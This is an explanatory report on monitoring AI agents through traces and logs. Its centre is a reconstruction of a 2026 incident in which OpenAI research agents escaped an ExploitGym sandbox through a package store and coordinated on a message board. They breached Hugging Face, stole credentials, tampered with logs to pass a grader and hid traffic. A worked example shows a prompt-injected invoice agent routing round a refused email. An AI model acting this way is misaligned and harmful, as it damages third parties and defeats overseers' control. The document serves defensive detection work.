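Comparing the set of planned tools with the set of tools used would miss an email to a stranger, because `send_mail` was in the plan. The comparison ignores the tools' arguments, their order and how many times each one ran. An agent that writes its plan after reading a hidden instruction could also include the harmful step in the plan, and the two sets would then match. Uncompromised agents change their plans too, for example when a file is missing, so an unplanned tool is worth investigating but doesn't prove there is a problem.

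BekchiAI makes a similar check on web addresses. It builds a list of trusted hosts from the plan and from approved addresses, and labels any other host as ungrounded. If the host's name is within two single-character edits of a trusted one, as `examp1e.com` is of `example.com`, BekchiAI labels it a likely imposter. This could catch an agent that followed a link to a fake supplier site. Toruk's published test scores measure how well four models complete tasks, so they are not evidence of how often either check finds harm.

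### Learning normal sequences with TraceAegis

A company can also learn what normal work looks like from past runs. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this with tool-gateway logs alone. It uses each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, and does not require the agent's instructions or reasoning.

One of the agents used to test TraceAegis directs patients to hospital departments. It normally looks up the symptoms, analyses the description and then calls the tool for each suitable department. TraceAegis learns this order from normal runs and arranges the tools in levels. The department tools share a level because the agent may call them in any order. TraceAegis then splits each run into short chains, such as "look up symptoms, analyse, orthopaedics". A language model summarises the conditions that lead to each chain, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads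 to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis checks a new run in two steps. It first looks for chains that have not occurred before, such as a call to a department before anyone has looked up the symptoms. If the order is familiar, it then checks the conditions. For example, a run in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the first check but fail the second.

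Liu and colleagues compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the runs without its rules. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V3 for the hospital agent and for an agent that submits purchase requests. The last column is calculated from the paper's reported precision, recall and accuracy.

| Agent | Method | Abnormal runs found | Normal runs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Model alone | 77.7% | 5% |
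| Hospital | TraceAegis | 96.3% | 3% |
| Purchasing | Model alone | 75.7% | 4% |
| Purchasing | TraceAegis | 93.3% | 7% |

TraceAegis found many more abnormal runs for both agents, but it also raised more false alarms for the purchasing agent. Splitting runs into chains contributed the most. Removing that step lowered precision for the hospital agent from 97% to 65%, while removing the learned conditions lowered it only to 90%.

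The paper's figures imply that about half of the test runs were abnormal. If only ten sessions in 100,000 were bad, the hospital detector, with the same error rates, would raise about ten correct alerts and 3,300 false ones, a precision of roughly 0.3%. That is too low to send alerts straight to staff, but TraceAegis could still help choose which sessions a model reviewer should read.

In a separate exercise, a technology company's security testers altered 140 sequences of actions by an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one, the agent wrote its report before it had finished checking the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of the altered sequences (94%). Its tests were more varied than AgentSight's, which used a single attack, but in both cases the researchers prepared the attacks they were looking for.

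TraceAegis should suit the invoice agent, which does the same few things every day. If the agent has only ever emailed the purchasing manager, a learned condition on the recipient could flag a message to a stranger, even when the order of calls is normal. A general office assistant has no such routine, so every new kind of request could look abnormal. The past runs also have to be clean, because if the agent was already sending data to the wrong person, TraceAegis would learn that as normal behaviour.

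### How OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents

OpenAI uses language models to review agents that its staff run, including its coding agent Codex. The company monitored internal coding agents before 2026, but not every training run or other use of its models with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It widened its monitoring after some of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

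OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in late October, sets out four layers of automated monitoring followed by human response:

| Layer | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
| Model reviewer | The recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use |
| Investigative agent | The agent's wider history; it can run code in isolation to examine evidence |
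| Automated investigation | For sensitive work, the transcript together with network logs and other telemetry |

The last layer could detect a connection in a network log that the agent's own transcript does not explain.

OpenAI monitors all internal Codex traffic, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that this traffic skips the probes and goes directly to the model reviewer. The reviewer checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. A turn is all the work an agent does in response to one message, so an agent could cause damage during a long turn before the first check. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

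For most other traffic, OpenAI sends the reviewer whatever the probes flag, plus a random 5% of what they pass. OpenAI can use this random sample to estimate how many problems the probes miss. If the reviewer found three real problems in a month's sample, there would probably be about 60 in all the traffic the probes had passed. The estimate would leave out any problem that the reviewer also fails to recognise.

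In August, OpenAI said its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. At that ratio, a company that spends $10,000 a month running agents would spend another $2,000 on monitoring. However, OpenAI says the ratio varies substantially between workloads, and its estimate comes from its research systems, not from office agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors.

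OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for an hour if both periods ran out. OpenAI responded faster in September, when a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Diario TI reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Such response times can limit a long intrusion, but they are too slow to stop the invoice agent, which finishes its task in nine seconds.

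OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview doesn't give the number of flags or the share that people confirmed. The fall in flags is only weak evidence of a fall in harm, because 92% of flagged sessions in Snowflake's first review turned out to be authorised work.

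### The model's written reasoning as evidence

OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's written reasoning, which can help explain an action. If an agent deletes a folder of invoices, its reasoning may show that it mistook the folder for a temporary copy. The company would then correct the folder's label or the agent's instructions instead of searching for an attacker.

Access to this reasoning depends on who runs the model. OpenAI can read the original reasoning text from its own models, but its customers may not be able to. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advises developers not to train the reasoning to follow content rules, because such training can lead a model to hide its intent. Without that training, the reasoning may be unfit to show to users, so OpenAI suggests that a separate model could summarize it for them. A company that runs an openly available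 model on its own servers can record the full text and could also build activation probes, which need access to the model's internals.

Most companies that buy access to a commercial model should therefore base their detection on tool calls and their effects, and treat any reasoning they receive as additional evidence. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's written reasoning is less reliable for monitoring than Sol's. Astra may have received fewer flags in the Codex simulation partly because the reviewer had less useful information. OpenAI could test this by having a reviewer compare the two models using only their recorded actions.

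## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: what each side's monitoring recorded

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI staff first noticed warning signs around late May and investigated two alerts before the break-in. Hugging Face's security tools also produced signals while the agents were inside. Both companies had relevant records, but neither understood them in time to prevent the theft.

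### From a test to another company's servers

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Most of the harmful activity came from an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran for its research environment.

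The agents left notes for each other in this store and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then took over a test application that another organisation was running on the cloud service Modal, and used it as a base. Between July 11 and 13 they entered Hugging Face through flaws in its dataset-processing system, helped by credentials that users had exposed online. They ran commands on 41 production workers, copied credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

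Evidence of these actions ended up in several places:

| Place | Who controlled it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test sandboxes | OpenAI | The agents' reasoning, commands and results |
| Package store | OpenAI | Messages between agents, outside requests, new administrator accounts |
| Test application on Modal | A Modal customer | Logs of the agents' commands |
| Account at a storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | A user of that service | Attack files and stolen credentials |
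| Production systems | Hugging Face | Logs from dataset processors and interfaces, network records, SIEM alerts |
| Public repositories on Hugging Face | The agents, through user accounts | Tools, command output and stolen files |

### OpenAI's four warnings

| Date | Signal | Telemetry layer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet against the rules | Not stated; an internal team noticed | OpenAI describes none |
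| June 27 | A port sweep, in which software checks machines for open network services | Network activity, through a security monitoring tool | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| July 5 | The package store had stopped working late on July 4 | Service monitoring | Staff found that agents had administrator access, and took the store offline |
| July 19 | Unusual identity-related calls involving the package store's roles | Cloud identity and API activity, through the security monitoring tool | Staff stopped ExploitGym and began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

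The team that noticed the agents in May had evidence of unauthorised cooperation and unauthorised internet access, the two problems behind the July incident. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The company does not explain in its report who heard about the May observation.

On May 26, some OpenAI research agents used WebCache, a gateway that gave them web access, to write files to Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials. WebCache logged the writes, so a rule that flagged research agents writing to outside sites could have caught this activity from that log alone. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May episode is connected to the July break-in.

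On June 27, responders learned from the port-sweep alert that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They do not seem to have known that agents had gained administrator access to the store the evening before. OpenAI doesn't say why it let the run continue. One possible reason is that agents' task in ExploitGym is to attack software, so a port sweep could look like part of the assignment. Snowflake's reviewers had the opposite problem, since most of the sessions they checked were authorised work that had looked like an attack.

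Agents created two administrator accounts in the package store on June 26, more than 14 days before they first read data from a Hugging Face worker. An alert for every new administrator in the store would need no language model and would probably produce few false alarms, because staff rarely need to create such accounts. The alert would work only if the store sent its account changes to the SIEM. By July 20, responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

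The agents used the package store so heavily that it stopped working, which triggered the July 5 alert. Staff found the compromise while restoring the store. By then, agents had held administrator access for about nine days, and they might have kept it longer if they had generated less traffic.

OpenAI's staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaws and rebuilt the package store, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached an outside website again. The repairs had closed particular routes, but the agents still had the same tasks and a package store to probe. Responders also did not fully understand how agents in separate runs were helping each other.

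Many of those tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board. A monitoring team with limited capacity could therefore start by reviewing long runs on tasks that no model has solved.

In the rebuilt environment, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the package store failed on July 6. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct connection to the internet, and the agent then reached the internet through the package store. OpenAI's report mentions no alert for either event. A single blocked connection from a sandbox may mean only that a program is checking for an update, but a blocked connection followed by outside traffic through another service would justify a closer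 look.

### The alert on July 19

The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. Responders linked the unusual API calls to an ExploitGym run, but at first they had no evidence of a connection to Hugging Face.

The agents kept working while OpenAI investigated. From 14:43, they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud store. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which could have put later monitoring at risk. At 15:59, they got full control of the machine running the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. An alert that paused the run automatically, or let the first responder pause it, could have prevented much of this.

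According to OpenAI, the agents' attacks on its own infrastructure were not part of the chain that led into Hugging Face. The alert therefore came from separate activity. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems on July 19, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced the attack back to it.

### Hugging Face's signals and their priority

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company first found the attack with the help of AI. Its detection system collects security telemetry and uses language models to separate real signals from everyday noise. The disclosure says "it was the correlation of those signals that flagged the compromise".

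Hugging Face gave a fuller account on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), by Hugo Larcher, Adrien Carreira and two colleagues. Two summaries of it seem to disagree about whether the signals were correlated. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several layers produced signals, including the SIEM and software that analyses running programs, but that "what was missing was correlation". The security company Anzenna reports that Hugging Face's AI tools combined the signals into "a coherent attack signal" but did not raise the alert's priority or call the staff on duty.

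Anzenna's version fits the other evidence better. It quotes Hugging Face's wording and matches the July 16 disclosure. Even noze attributes the failure to the alert's criticality staying too low. Hugging Face's first list of repairs also includes paging a responder within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week. Most likely, the tools connected the events but the resulting alert looked less urgent than it was, so people did not recognize the full attack while it was spreading.

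The timing probably made this worse. The agents first read data from a Hugging Face worker early on a Saturday, and their last recorded action was on Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut network access. In its disclosure that Thursday, Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It does not say when the combined alert fired, as Anzenna points out, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many hours of delay the low priority caused.

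Correlation may also have been too slow. Extracts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* describe thousands of weak signals spread across several systems. Most of the agents' actions failed, and the few that succeeded were hard to find among the failures. The account ends by calling for detection that can connect such events quickly enough to keep up.

Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent made every destructive cloud API call as a dry run, which simulates the action without carrying it out. A detector that looked only for deleted or altered resources would have missed these calls. A rule that examined the requests could have flagged them, because a program that processes datasets should rarely need to test what it can delete.

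The agents' traffic was also hard to detect because they sent commands and stolen data through ordinary public services, including Hugging Face's own platform. As noze notes, these services have good reputations, so alarms that check for known malicious addresses would not go off. Comparing the traffic with the worker's normal destinations would have been more likely to reveal it.

Elastic has since matched stages of the intrusion to rules in its endpoint and SIEM products. The matches can help companies that lack such rules, but they don't show whether the rules would have stopped the attack. Hugging Face already had signals from similar detection layers, and more alerts of the same priority might not have changed the outcome.

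### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13 and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The most useful source was the test application on Modal. While stopping the intrusion, the security team retrieved some of the agents' logs from this machine, which neither company owned. Investigators then matched the commands in those logs with records from Hugging Face's dataset processors and public interface.

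| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity, according to noze |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's environment and setting up communications |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for information |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Entering and spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

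About 28% of the actions came before the agents first read data from Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, so the total covers the whole campaign, not only what happened inside the company. The total is a minimum because it counts only the actions investigators could recover.

The agents had divided, compressed and encrypted many of their messages, so investigators could not read them directly from the logs. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after they worked out the encryption key. Without the key, the company would have had an incomplete list of credentials to replace, and some stolen ones might have continued to work.

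Hugging Face used language models for much of this analysis. It first sent large amounts of real attack material to commercial models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but their safety controls blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The security team then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own servers. The team finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company's environment.

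Hugging Face advises other security teams to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run themselves. This is sound advice for any company that expects to analyse attacks with language models, though following it requires suitable hardware and staff who know how to use it. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safety controls on commercial models. Providers could reduce the problem by giving verified security teams access in advance.

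A model can misread a log entry, and Hugging Face gives no error rate for its reconstruction. Other evidence supports the most important findings. For example, noze reports that network flow logs ruled out bulk extraction from an internal database, a conclusion that does not depend on a model's reading of the agents' commands.

OpenAI's account of the agents' activity, published a month later, describes a change to a private Hugging Face code repository and a draft request to merge it. It says the request was closed and the branch deleted. According to noze, Hugging Face's review had found no unauthorised commits or branches. Both accounts can be right if the review looked only at what remained in the repositories. An investigator who wants to know what an attacker tried also needs the repository's activity log.

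### Matching the records on July 20

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact before they knew they were investigating the same incident. On July 16, Hugging Face said it did not know which language model the attacker had used. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a Hugging Face customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the agents' account at Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which reconstructs events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two investigations concerned the same attack. OpenAI's report is slightly more cautious, saying that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials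 and listing two further matches.

| Shared detail | In OpenAI's investigation | In Hugging Face's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | In files that the agents had stored at Organization 1 | Stolen during the attack and already replaced |
| Storage account | The agents' staging area | Appeared in its records of the attack |
| Hostname | The address of OpenAI's own package store | Appeared in its records of the attack |

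The two matching credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because several attackers can find and use the same exposed credential. Agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, and OpenAI does not specify whether the two matching credentials were of this kind or came from Hugging Face's production systems. The storage account was more specific evidence, and the hostname pointed directly to OpenAI. Together, the three details make a coincidence very unlikely.

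The match happened only because OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked. Nothing in the two companies' logs linked an agent's run at OpenAI to a request at Hugging Face. If the companies had compared hostnames and account names on July 17, they might have found the connection three days earlier, before the agents did further damage inside OpenAI on July 19. But Hugging Face would have needed to find the hostname by then, and its published accounts give no date for that discovery. A company that reports an attack could share such identifiers privately with customers and suppliers while keeping them out of its public statement.

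### Attempts to change the records

OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. This aim was explicit in their written reasoning. OpenAI saw little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

OpenAI observed attempts to alter the record of tool use, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors received. This supports keeping an agent's log out of its reach, but the evidence covers only the attempts OpenAI noticed. A successful deletion could go unnoticed if no other record of the action survived.

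The agents also removed some evidence elsewhere. Hugging Face's timeline includes cleanup on July 13, and on July 19 the agents deleted cloud resources they had created inside OpenAI's systems. Audit logs remain useful in such cases because they can show a resource's creation and deletion. The theft of the sensor credentials is a reason to protect the monitoring tool's accounts at least as carefully as the systems it monitors.

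### What outsiders found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour at its offices over a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

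Greenblatt's post of the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13. Within four hours, the agents developed a cheat that worked for all of ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, including by tampering with logs. The reported tampering supports OpenAI's statement that agents tried to alter records.

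The researchers' account also changes the picture of what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the test solutions, according to a passage in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt's summary suggests that much of their effort went into making a cheat look like a valid answer. A monitor that looks only for stolen solutions could miss that effort, so the scoring system's records deserve as much attention as the test environment's.

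The assessment was a useful but narrow check on the agents' conduct. OpenAI could redact the report, although the report says that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. OpenAI also chose the period that counted as the incident, July 7 to 13, which leaves out the warnings in May and June and the alert on July 19. The assessment is therefore little help in judging whether OpenAI's staff handled their alerts well.

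The security company HiddenLayer found two public repositories through its threat-monitoring system, where the agents had stored tools and stolen data. According to *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), HiddenLayer catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them, all uploaded within about eight and a half hours on July 11 and 12. Some of the agents' status messages were unencrypted, so researchers could follow parts of the attack command by command.

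Anyone who found these repositories during the attack could have taken a working cloud credential from them. The files also suggest that the agents often repeated themselves. They rebuilt the same tool several times and, within six minutes, attacked six copies of the same program with identical results. A rule that counted repeated actions might have caught this without interpreting any single action. However, HiddenLayer's evidence covers only part of one day, and many of the files remain encrypted.

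In September, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the site as early as May 13, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Two other experts agreed that the activity matched OpenAI's agents, though nobody found evidence that it led to a breach.

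OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event. Its August report describes the use of one exposed credential to look for a file that day, but does not mention an attempt to probe the site. The same Reuters report says that OpenAI's staff learned of its agents' role in another incident, at the software service RubyGems, only after an outside group had found it. OpenAI had reviewed millions of past runs by August, but these discoveries suggest that its search was still incomplete.

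### Would OpenAI's review model have caught the agents?

The test environment did not include auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding product Codex. With auto-review on, a second model examines each tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs, and can block it or ask the user to confirm it. After the incident, OpenAI applied this model to records of some of the runs involved and reported that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

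OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not say how many runs it tested or how it chose them. A small number would leave a lot of room for error, since a model that did well in all of 20 randomly chosen runs could still do badly in about one run in seven overall.

The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, which is important here because agents in ExploitGym are assigned to hack. OpenAI says its standard customer safeguards would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe. A reviewer that reacts to hacking in general would flag nearly every run, including those in which the agent attacked only its assigned target. Like Snowflake's detector, the reviewer would need information about each agent's authorised scope. OpenAI could measure the false-alarm rate by running auto-review on ExploitGym sessions in which the agent stayed within its limits.

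A replay also cannot show how the agents would have responded to a refusal. They often looked for another route when something blocked them. Auto-review might have stopped them, slowed them down or sent them towards an action that it didn't recognise. An automatic test may also have no user to answer a request for confirmation.

OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has introduced since the incident would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The report does not describe a test supporting this claim or identify the activity that would have triggered the page. OpenAI built the system after studying the incident, so it knew what the system had to catch.

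With about 1,200 agents on the message board, even a poor detector would probably have raised at least one alert. If it had a 1% chance of flagging each agent, independently of the others, the chance of missing all of them would have been 0.99^1200, or about one in 170,000. OpenAI did receive alerts on June 27 and July 5. Paging someone earlier would have helped only if that person had stopped the evaluation.

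### OpenAI's planned changes

OpenAI's August 2026 report describes changes to monitoring and response, many of them still under way at publication. Several correspond to weaknesses seen in the incident.

| Weakness in the incident | Planned change |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning focused on coding agents, not research runs | Extend it to all work in which a model has tools |
| Uneven visibility across research systems | A common minimum of identity, network and control-plane monitoring |
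| Agents gained control of underlying machines | More sensors on those machines |
| Leaders did not know about the message board | Escalation rules that cover unauthorised contact between agents or runs |
| Agents worked for hours after the July 19 alert | Tools to find and stop evaluations by agent, task or type of work |
| Nobody had found the gaps before the agents did | Decoys that raise an alert when someone uses them, and automatic tests of the controls |

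The escalation rules may matter more than the extra sensors. People at OpenAI saw the message board in May and June, but this did not lead them to stop the tests. OpenAI plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must take part, and who can pause the work.

The June 27 alert was real, so OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm would have led to a pause, but only if the monitoring system had put the alert in the most severe category. A port sweep during a hacking test might not qualify. OpenAI's new trigger for unauthorised coordination would fit better, because responders had found the message board by then.

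OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond. This wouldn't help when someone looks at the evidence and decides to continue, as happened in June.

Decoys could make that decision easier. A decoy might be a false credential that no legitimate task needs, so an agent that uses it has almost certainly gone outside its assignment. An alert triggered by its use would be easier to interpret than one triggered by a port sweep, but would miss agents that never came across the decoy. The automatic tests could check every few days whether the alert still reaches someone who can stop the run.

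## Combining the records into one detection system

OpenAI and Hugging Face both had records of the July intrusion, but the evidence was stored in separate places and people combined it too late. A company that runs agents can decide in advance which fields link its records, which rule takes effect first and who may stop a run.

### Six records side by side

The table assumes that the company has switched on every record, including the text of prompts and tool results in the trace.

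| Record | Who writes it | Could the agent alter it? | Shows instructions? | Shows effects? | Usual delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application trace | Harness | Yes, if it gains control of the harness before export | Yes | Only what tools report back | Seconds | Actions outside instrumented code |
| Tool gateway log | Gateway | Only by breaking into the gateway | Tool arguments, not the user's request | The tool server's response | Under a second | Calls by other routes |
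| Identity and audit log | Cloud provider | Not the original; it could delete stored copies if its role allows | No | Use of roles, changes to resources | Minutes | Purpose of the action |
| Data-access log | Cloud provider | As above | No | Which data it read or wrote | Minutes | Services for which nobody enabled it |
| Network log | Cloud provider | As above | No | Connections and data volume | Up to about 20 minutes | Content of the traffic |
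| Kernel record | Sensor on the agent's machine | Yes, if it gains root access | Only if the sensor also reads model traffic | Programs, files and connections | Seconds | Work on other machines |

The trace is the best source for instructions, but the harness that writes it often runs on the same machine as the agent's commands, so the agent may be able to alter it. The provider's logs are harder to alter but arrive later. They also cover activity outside the harness, since AWS says CloudTrail records calls from any client. A company needs at least one record of instructions and one record of effects that the agent cannot change.

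### A misleading invoice, second by second

Suppose a lamp supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the company's negotiated price list to an outside address. The clerk asks the invoice agent to check it. The agent runs on a virtual machine in the company's AWS account, where the company runs a kernel sensor and collects network logs. The agent's role can read more folders than its job requires, and it can run shell commands because it uses scripts to process scanned invoices.

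All times and identifiers below are invented. The last column gives the time at which a detection rule could first use the record.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Records and identifiers | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05:00 | The harness opens a trace and gets temporary credentials | Trace `4e1c`, session `s-88`; audit log: role session `run-91c2`, user `clerk-0417`, key `ASIAEXAMPLE2` | Trace in seconds; audit log about 10:08 |
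| 10:05:02 | The agent reads the lamp invoice | Trace `4e1c`; data-access log: request `R-101`, same key | As above |
| 10:05:05 | The agent reads the price list | Trace `4e1c`; data-access log: request `R-102`, same key | As above |
| 10:05:08 | The agent tries to email the price list, and the gateway refuses | Gateway log: trace `4e1c`, session `s-88` | At once |
| 10:05:11 | The agent runs a command that uploads the list instead | Trace `4e1c`, process 4120; kernel record: process 4120 and its child 4123 | 10:05:12 |
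| 10:05:11 | Process 4123 connects to an unknown address | Kernel record: process 4123, local port 51544; network log: the same port, 240 kilobytes sent | Kernel record 10:05:12; network log about 10:20 |
| 10:05:16 | The clerk receives a correct answer about the lamps | Trace `4e1c` | Seconds |

The gateway's rule about recipients fires first, at 10:05:08. The kernel sensor raises an alert at 10:05:12 because a program the agent started has contacted an unfamiliar address. The AWS rule about unfamiliar folders does not fire until about 10:08, although the agent opened the price list before it did anything else suspicious. A rule about large transfers would not fire, because 240 kilobytes is an ordinary amount.

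The run should have ended when the email was refused, because the harness had by then recorded both the agent's read of a confidential file unrelated to lamps and its attempt to message a stranger. Instead, the harness let the agent continue with the file and a shell. A better rule would pause the run whenever an outgoing message is refused after the agent has read confidential data. If the clerk had asked the agent to write to a new supplier, the pause would delay her by a minute. The company could also apply the folder rule in the harness, before the read, instead of waiting three minutes for the data-access log.

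### Fields that join the records

The trace ID reaches the gateway log only if the harness sends it with each call. The session ID is less exact because it covers the whole conversation.

The storage service's request ID, here `R-102`, is the best link between the trace and the cloud's logs. If the harness did not save it, the investigator can use the temporary key and the role session `run-91c2` instead.

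Process IDs link the trace to the kernel record. Both records also need the machine's name and the process's start time, because operating systems reuse IDs. A container may number its processes differently from the host, so the harness and the sensor can record different IDs for the same process. The local port then connects process 4123 to the entry in the network log.

Time is the weakest of these links. According to AWS, a CloudTrail timestamp records when a request was completed, by the clock of the machine that served it. A span also records when the call began. CloudTrail times are in whole seconds, so two reads within the same second get the same timestamp. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* warns that the log files do not list calls in order. An investigator who has only times should allow a few seconds either way and treat the match as probable.

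Levine and colleagues recommend keeping three identities apart: whoever started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the identity the receiving service accepted. Here they are `clerk-0417`, the invoice agent and the role session `run-91c2`. Shah and Kathrotia would add the ID of any approval and the number of times the agent has used it. An investigator could then see whether an agent used permission for one email to send two.

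Each missing layer would leave a different gap in this case:

| Missing record | What the company would lose |
|---|---|
| Application trace | The hidden instruction and the clerk's actual request |
| Tool gateway log | The first alert; without the gateway itself, the email would have gone out |
| Identity and audit log | The link from the temporary key to the run and the clerk |
| Data-access log | Independent evidence that the agent read the price list |
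| Network log | The amount of data sent, which can be compared with the size of the list |
| Kernel record | The alert at 10:05:12 and the name of the program that made the connection |

The upload was about the right size to contain the prices, but the traffic was encrypted, so even the records from every layer together don't prove that the prices were in it. The company should still assume that the stranger has them.

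### Matching the response to the delay

| Stage | Evidence | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The proposed call, its arguments and the agent's permissions | Refuse the call or hold it for approval |
| Within seconds | Trace events, refusals, kernel records | Pause the run and cut the machine's outside connections |
| Within minutes | Audit and data-access logs, then network logs | Revoke credentials and search for other uses of them |
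| Hours or days later | Whole sessions and groups of related sessions | Narrow permissions, correct rules, inform the people affected |

Stopping a run does not revoke its credentials, so if the agent has sent its key to an outsider, the key will still work. If the company revokes the key first, the script keeps running and may still hold other passwords. In the lamp case, responders should pause the run at once and then revoke its credentials, because they don't yet know what else the script sent.

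On AWS, an administrator can deny all requests from a role's sessions that began before a chosen time. This also interrupts the agent's other tasks, which is one more reason to give each agent its own role.

Automatic responses make most sense when someone can easily undo them. A paused invoice check can resume ten minutes later, so a company can accept some false alarms in exchange for speed. A person should approve deleting an agent's files or permanently disabling its account. The person on duty also needs authority to stop a run before the cause is clear. OpenAI's agents kept working for more than five hours after the July 19 alert while staff investigated.

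### JADEPUFFER: can delayed logs contain an agent?

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. The agent belonged to the attacker, so the victim had no trace from the agent itself and could have detected it only through its effects.

The agent entered an internet-facing server running Langflow, a framework for building AI applications, through a known flaw. It searched that server for credentials. It then attacked a separate production server with a database and a configuration service, where it added an administrator account for itself. The first login with this account failed:

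| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:34:36 | Login fails |
| 19:34:48 | The agent tests two possible explanations |
| 19:35:07 | It deletes the faulty account and creates a corrected one |
| 19:35:18 | Login succeeds |

The repair came 31 seconds after the failure, and the agent gained access 11 seconds later. An alert on the new administrator account could have helped if it had reached an automatic control within those 42 seconds, but an on-call engineer would not have had time to respond.

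CloudTrail would be too slow for that. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured a week of deliveries to storage in the accounts of Tracebit, a company that sells cloud decoys. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took over ten minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours. Nearly all events in the least active region took five minutes, so a company with little traffic should plan for that delay. An agent working at the speed of JADEPUFFER's repair could correct nearly ten such mistakes in five minutes.

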